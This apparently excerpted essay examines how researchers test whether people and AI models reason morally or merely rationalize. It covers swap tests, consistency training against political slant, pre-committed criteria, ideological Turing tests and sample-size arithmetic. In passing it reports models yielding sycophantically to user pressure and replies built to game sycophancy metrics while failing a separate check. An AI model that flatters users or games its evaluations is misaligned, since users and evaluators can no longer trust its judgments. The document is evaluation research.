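A model that approves of everything has no slant, so researchers also need to change details that ought to matter. UAB Reporter (2026), a university news site, describes such a proposal by the philosopher Joshua May and colleagues, including researchers at Google DeepMind. A competent judge should recognize that lying to a spouse is usually wrong but not if the lie protects a surprise party, and should ignore whether it happens on a Monday or a Tuesday. The proposal also calls for cases the model hasn't seen before, since it may have learned the standard dilemmas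 along with what people say about them. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes this danger as a "facsimile problem", in which a model imitates the surface of moral reasoning without having stable commitments.

A skilled rationalizer can also pass the test by guessing what the researcher is looking for, or by declining to judge either governor. If she sees both versions and her answers differ, she can usually find some difference between the cases and call it relevant.

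### Training a model to pass

Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, built a swap test for political writing and trained a model to do well on it. The test has 50 pairs of counterparts, such as Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan, or gun control and Second Amendment rights. A model has to describe each counterpart as good, bad, right and wrong, with each request phrased five ways, which makes 1,000 paired requests. Another model, GPT-5.5, then gives the replies two scores. "Sentiment consistency" measures how evenly the paired replies treat their subjects, including in tone, emphasis and demands for evidence. "Helpfulness consistency" measures how fully the replies do what the user asked.

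They used two scores because a model can get a high sentiment score by hedging everything, which makes its replies useless, or a high helpfulness score by adopting whatever slant the request invites, which makes them one-sided. Claude 3 Opus, an older model, had the highest sentiment score of any model without the new training (48.6%) and the lowest helpfulness score (24.4%). The helpfulness score has another weakness. It is an average over single replies, so a model that fully helped one side and refused the other would score 50%, the same as a model that half-helped both.

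Phan and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open-weight model, on about 1,000 prompts. When asked how good or bad a political position was, the model earned reward for answering fully. When asked to describe a disputed topic, it earned the most reward for answers that Gemini 3.1 Pro judged to be midway between a left-leaning and a right-leaning sample. The researchers multiplied this reward for balance by a reward for helpfulness, so a balanced but empty answer earned nothing.

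| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment consistency | 20.9% | 61.5% |
| Helpfulness consistency | 51.6% | 95.1% |
| Even-handedness, on another group's test | 82% | 98% |
| Typical inequality in valuing lives, by race | 38-fold | 3.3-fold |
| Typical inequality in valuing lives, by political orientation | 28-fold | 4.8-fold |

The last two rows come from choices between outcomes that affect different groups. They show the factor by which the value the model implicitly puts on a person in one group typically differs from the value for a person in a reference group, with 1 meaning equality. The figures are converted from the logarithms that Phan and colleagues report.

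The model learned more than how to handle the 50 pairs. One of the test's phrasings, "Tell me how good X is", also appeared in training, but sentiment consistency roughly tripled on two that did not, rising from 17.8% to 52.2% for requests for supporting evidence and from 20.2% to 60.5% for requests for an argument. The choices about lives are the best evidence of a general change because they look nothing like the training prompts. The even-handedness result is weaker evidence because that test also pairs requests from opposing sides and checks whether the model helps with both.

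None of this establishes that the model became fairer, because fairness sometimes requires unequal treatment. One of the pairs is drug decriminalization and the war on drugs. If the evidence supports one of these policies better than the other, a model that treats them alike is misleading its users, and Phan and colleagues list such "false balance" among their forms of manipulation. Their midpoint also depends on two samples that Gemini wrote, so the trained model would inherit any imbalance in them. Their tests didn't check whether the replies had become more accurate, or what the model would do if a user revealed her politics halfway through a long conversation. The training made the model more even-handed on a range of political tasks, including some unlike those it was trained on, but we still don't know whether it judges a senator's lie the same way regardless of the senator's party.

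A score can also reward the wrong thing. *FIGS* (2026) produced replies designed to score as low as possible on three common measures of sycophancy. The replies passed, but most were so cold that they failed a separate check on whether they acknowledged the user's feelings appropriately.

### Choosing the principle first

A person can write down her principle, and what would change her mind, before she knows whom the principle favours. This catches people who adjust their standards to get the result they want. In *Constructed Criteria* (2005), Uhlmann and Cohen asked people to assign men and women to jobs that stereotypes link to one gender. Participants decided that the job required whatever credentials the candidate of the preferred gender had, rather than rating the men and women as having different strengths. When participants had to commit to their criteria before learning the applicants'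 gender, the discrimination disappeared.

Bargaining research also suggests that people interpret a case differently once they know which side they are on. A 1995 experiment found that negotiators who knew their role settled less often. *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (Hippel and Hoeppner, 2019) repeated the experiment with largely similar results.

The voter could write that she will trust any deterrence study that covers at least 20 years and controls for changes in policing, and that her confidence would halve if three such studies found a deterrent effect. An assistant could then show her each study's methods with the results removed. She could still cheat by setting a standard that no study can meet, or one so vague that she can interpret it later. Committing in advance works best when she can't guess the outcome, but she already knows which side a principle such as "the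 state must never kill" favours. It would therefore do more for her reading of the evidence than for her choice of principles.

Researchers can also have models commit to an answer first. *Moral Sycophancy in Vision Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which a model judges an image and the user then disagrees. Because the image stays the same, a reversal is a response to pressure. Without the first answer, researchers couldn't easily tell sycophancy from uncertainty. But a model that never changed its answer would pass, so the test also needs users with good objections. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) similarly criticizes studies that count every change from a model's first answer as giving in.

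### Conclusions that cost something

Someone who always concludes that she may do as she likes is probably rationalizing. A test could count how often a person reaches conclusions that go against her interests, but that count has to be compared with how often an impartial reader would reach them. If the evidence favours a voter's side on 30 questions out of 40, an impartial reader would reach only ten conclusions that the voter would find unwelcome.

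Experimenters can avoid this problem by assigning the interests at random. In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) gave 98 business students the same file on a road accident and assigned each to be either the plaintiff, suing for $100,000, or the defendant. The students predicted what a judge had awarded, were rewarded for accuracy, and then tried to settle out of court while legal fees mounted. Half of them first had to list the weaknesses in their own case.

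| | No list | Listed own weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff's prediction minus defendant's | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Pairs that failed to settle | 35% | 4% |

The students changed their conduct as well as their predictions, which is better evidence than a change in predictions alone. Simply telling people about the bias had made no difference in the researchers' earlier work, apparently because people expected it in their opponents and thought themselves immune. But the instructions in this experiment also told plaintiffs that awards are often lower than they expect, and told defendants that awards are often higher, so some students may have adjusted their figures in the direction suggested.

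Some plaintiffs and defendants still disagreed. Judging by the standard errors, the gaps varied more from pair to pair among students who had listed weaknesses. The tendency for each side's errors to favour itself mostly went away, so this bias can shrink even when people still disagree.

A rationalizer can pass a test for accepting unwelcome conclusions by conceding points on which she has little to lose. Those concessions can also make her seem fair, and so more convincing on the points she cares about. Checking whether people act on their conclusions makes this harder. Jefferson condemned slavery but kept hundreds of people enslaved, so he gave up very little by reaching that conclusion. Failing this check is less informative than passing it, because a person can judge honestly and then lack the will to act.

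### Stating the other side's case

In 2011 the economist Bryan Caplan proposed an ideological Turing test. The voter would write the case for executions as a supporter would put it, and real supporters would try to tell her essay from several written by other supporters. She would pass if they did no better than chance.

This test detects ignorance and caricature. If she thinks everyone who supports executions only wants revenge, she will fail, and she probably hasn't considered their best arguments. But passing only shows that she can state those arguments, as any good barrister can. She might even use the exercise to prepare her replies. She would also have to write the essay without help, since an assistant could write it for her. For a language model the test is nearly useless, because its first stage of training teaches it to imitate how different people write.

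### Meeting from opposite sides

If people who begin with opposite views reason separately about the same evidence and reach similar conclusions, their starting points probably didn't decide the result. The convergence that Conlon and Schwardmann found among people who talked to an ordinary chatbot is therefore somewhat reassuring. But they all talked to the same chatbot, which may have caused the convergence by moving everyone towards its own position.

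In an experiment by Lyu and colleagues, a rule-based model and an outcome-based one moved their users in different directions. Someone who had studied only one of the models might have seen its users' judgments converge and concluded that they were approaching the truth. A convincing test would therefore use several differently trained advisers and require people to reach roughly the same judgments whichever one they were given. Even then, participants could pass by choosing a middle position to seem reasonable.

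### Taking away the reason

If a reason really supports a verdict, losing the reason should lower confidence in the verdict. Suppose the voter says she would be 60% sure that abolition is right without the deterrence research, and that the research makes her 80% sure. If she learns that the research was fraudulent, she should go back to about 60%. If she stays at 80% and offers a new reason, the research probably didn't raise her confidence as much as she said.

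She needs to state the figures beforehand, because someone with several good reasons can lose one and justifiably keep her verdict. A skilled rationalizer can exploit this by giving so many reasons that no single one matters, or by relying on a reason that nobody could refute. Failing the test doesn't prove a motive either, because people often keep believing something after losing the evidence for it, even when they have nothing at stake. Babcock and colleagues cite work by Anderson in which this tendency weakened when people had to explain how the opposite could be true.

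With a model, a researcher can remove either an outside influence or a stated reason. Removing a hint and asking again, as Mirtaheri and Belkin did, shows whether the hint affected the answer. To test a stated reason, the researcher changes the facts of the case. If a model gives the victim's financial loss as its reason for condemning a lie, the researcher can run the case again with no money lost. If the model condemns the lie just as strongly, now because it damaged trust, either reason may be enough for that verdict. But if this happens with reason after reason, it becomes more likely that the verdict came before the reasons.

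### Asking again later

Someone who reaches a judgment in anger, or under the influence of a persuasive chatbot, may no longer hold it a month later. Researchers can ask people again after a delay, preferably once those people have heard from critics, whether they still accept both the judgment and the way they reached it. This identifies judgments that came from a passing mood or polite agreement.

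Testing whether a change in moral judgment lasts doesn't catch a lasting mistake. The shifts that Lyu and colleagues produced were still there two weeks later, although the two models had argued for different principles. The rule-based model's effect had partly faded by then, while the other model's showed no significant decline, but this difference is no reason to think either principle is truer.

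Criticism makes the test harder to pass, especially if the critics come from the group that the judgment would harm. But delay also gives a good reasoner time to think of replies. An AI assistant can supply a reply to each objection within seconds, and she may come back more confident because she believes she has considered the other side.

### One experiment with three scores

Researchers often score moral reasoning by how well people support their claims. *When Machines Join the Moral Circle* (2025) scored group discussions this way. Reasoning scores averaged 0.86 in groups with a supportive AI teammate, 0.77 with a contrarian one and 0.76 with none. The score rewards claims that come with reasons or qualifications, but people who are rationalizing can supply those as readily as anyone else.

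An experiment has to measure several things at once to tell the possibilities apart. Suppose researchers recruit people from two parties and give them the file on the governor who broke the purchasing law. They randomly assign each person a weak or a strong assistant, and a version of the file in which the governor belongs to the person's own party (congenial) or the other party (uncongenial). Nothing else in the file changes. Before reading the file, each person says whether a governor's party should affect how people judge such an act.

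After talking to the assistant, participants answer factual questions about the file, half on points that help the governor and half on points that don't. They also say whether the governor's decision was justified and write a short defence of their answer. Readers from neither party then rate the defences, with all party names removed, for persuasiveness.

All the figures in this table are invented:

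| | Facts right | Approve, congenial | Approve, uncongenial | Slant (points) | Persuasiveness (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak assistant | 60% | 60% | 40% | 20 | 5 |
| Strong assistant, if judgment improves | 80% | 52% | 48% | 4 | 7 |
| Strong assistant, if it serves rationalization | 60% | 70% | 30% | 40 | 7 |
| Strong assistant, if both happen | 80% | 70% | 30% | 40 | 7 |

In the row where judgment improves, people know more and the governor's party hardly affects their verdicts. In the rationalization row, they know no more than before, but the slant in their verdicts has doubled. When both happen, people understand the file better but are more selective in how they use what they have learned.

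A strong assistant helps people write well no matter what they have decided, so persuasiveness is 7 in all three cases and can't distinguish them on its own.

The first pattern would still leave some doubt, because both groups might be wrong about the governor and participants may have realized that the study was about party bias. Participants could also think they have good reason to trust their own party's governors more, so the researchers ask beforehand whether party should matter. If nearly everyone says it shouldn't, a slant of 40 points means that many of the verdicts violate the participants' own standard. Adding a group with no assistant would show whether the weak assistant had already changed people's judgments.

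### Why the sample has to be so large

The experiment asks whether the slant changes with the assistant, which statisticians call an interaction. It is much harder to detect than the slant itself. If N people are divided equally among the four combinations of assistant and version, and σ is the standard deviation of their verdicts, the standard errors are:

SE(average slant) = 2σ / √N

SE(change in slant) = 4σ / √N

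Researchers estimate the average slant by comparing one half of the sample with the other. To estimate the change in slant between assistants, they estimate the slant for each assistant separately, using half the people each time, and subtract one estimate from the other. Halving the sample multiplies the standard error by √2, and so does subtracting one uncertain estimate from another, so together they double it. Bringing the standard error back down to that of the average slant takes four times as many people.

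The change is often smaller than the slant, too. For yes-or-no verdicts that split about evenly, σ is 0.5. These are the samples that would give an 80% chance of a statistically significant result at the usual 5% level:

| What the researchers want to detect | People needed |
|---|---|
| An average slant of 20 points | About 200 |
| A 20-point change in the slant | About 800 |
| A 10-point change in the slant | About 3,100 |

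Detecting a change half the size of the slant takes 16 times as many people as detecting the slant itself. This is why Kahan and colleagues had much firmer evidence for a slant than for its widening. We would learn almost nothing from an experiment with 200 people that found no difference between the assistants.

Models are far cheaper to test. Klem and Peters calculated in advance how much data they needed and collected 57,000 responses, enough to show that the gap between the public and developer versions differed from model to model. But their moral test used the same 1,000 quarrels throughout. Asking a model about each quarrel repeatedly would measure its slant on those quarrels very precisely, but would give little evidence of how it would judge a different one.
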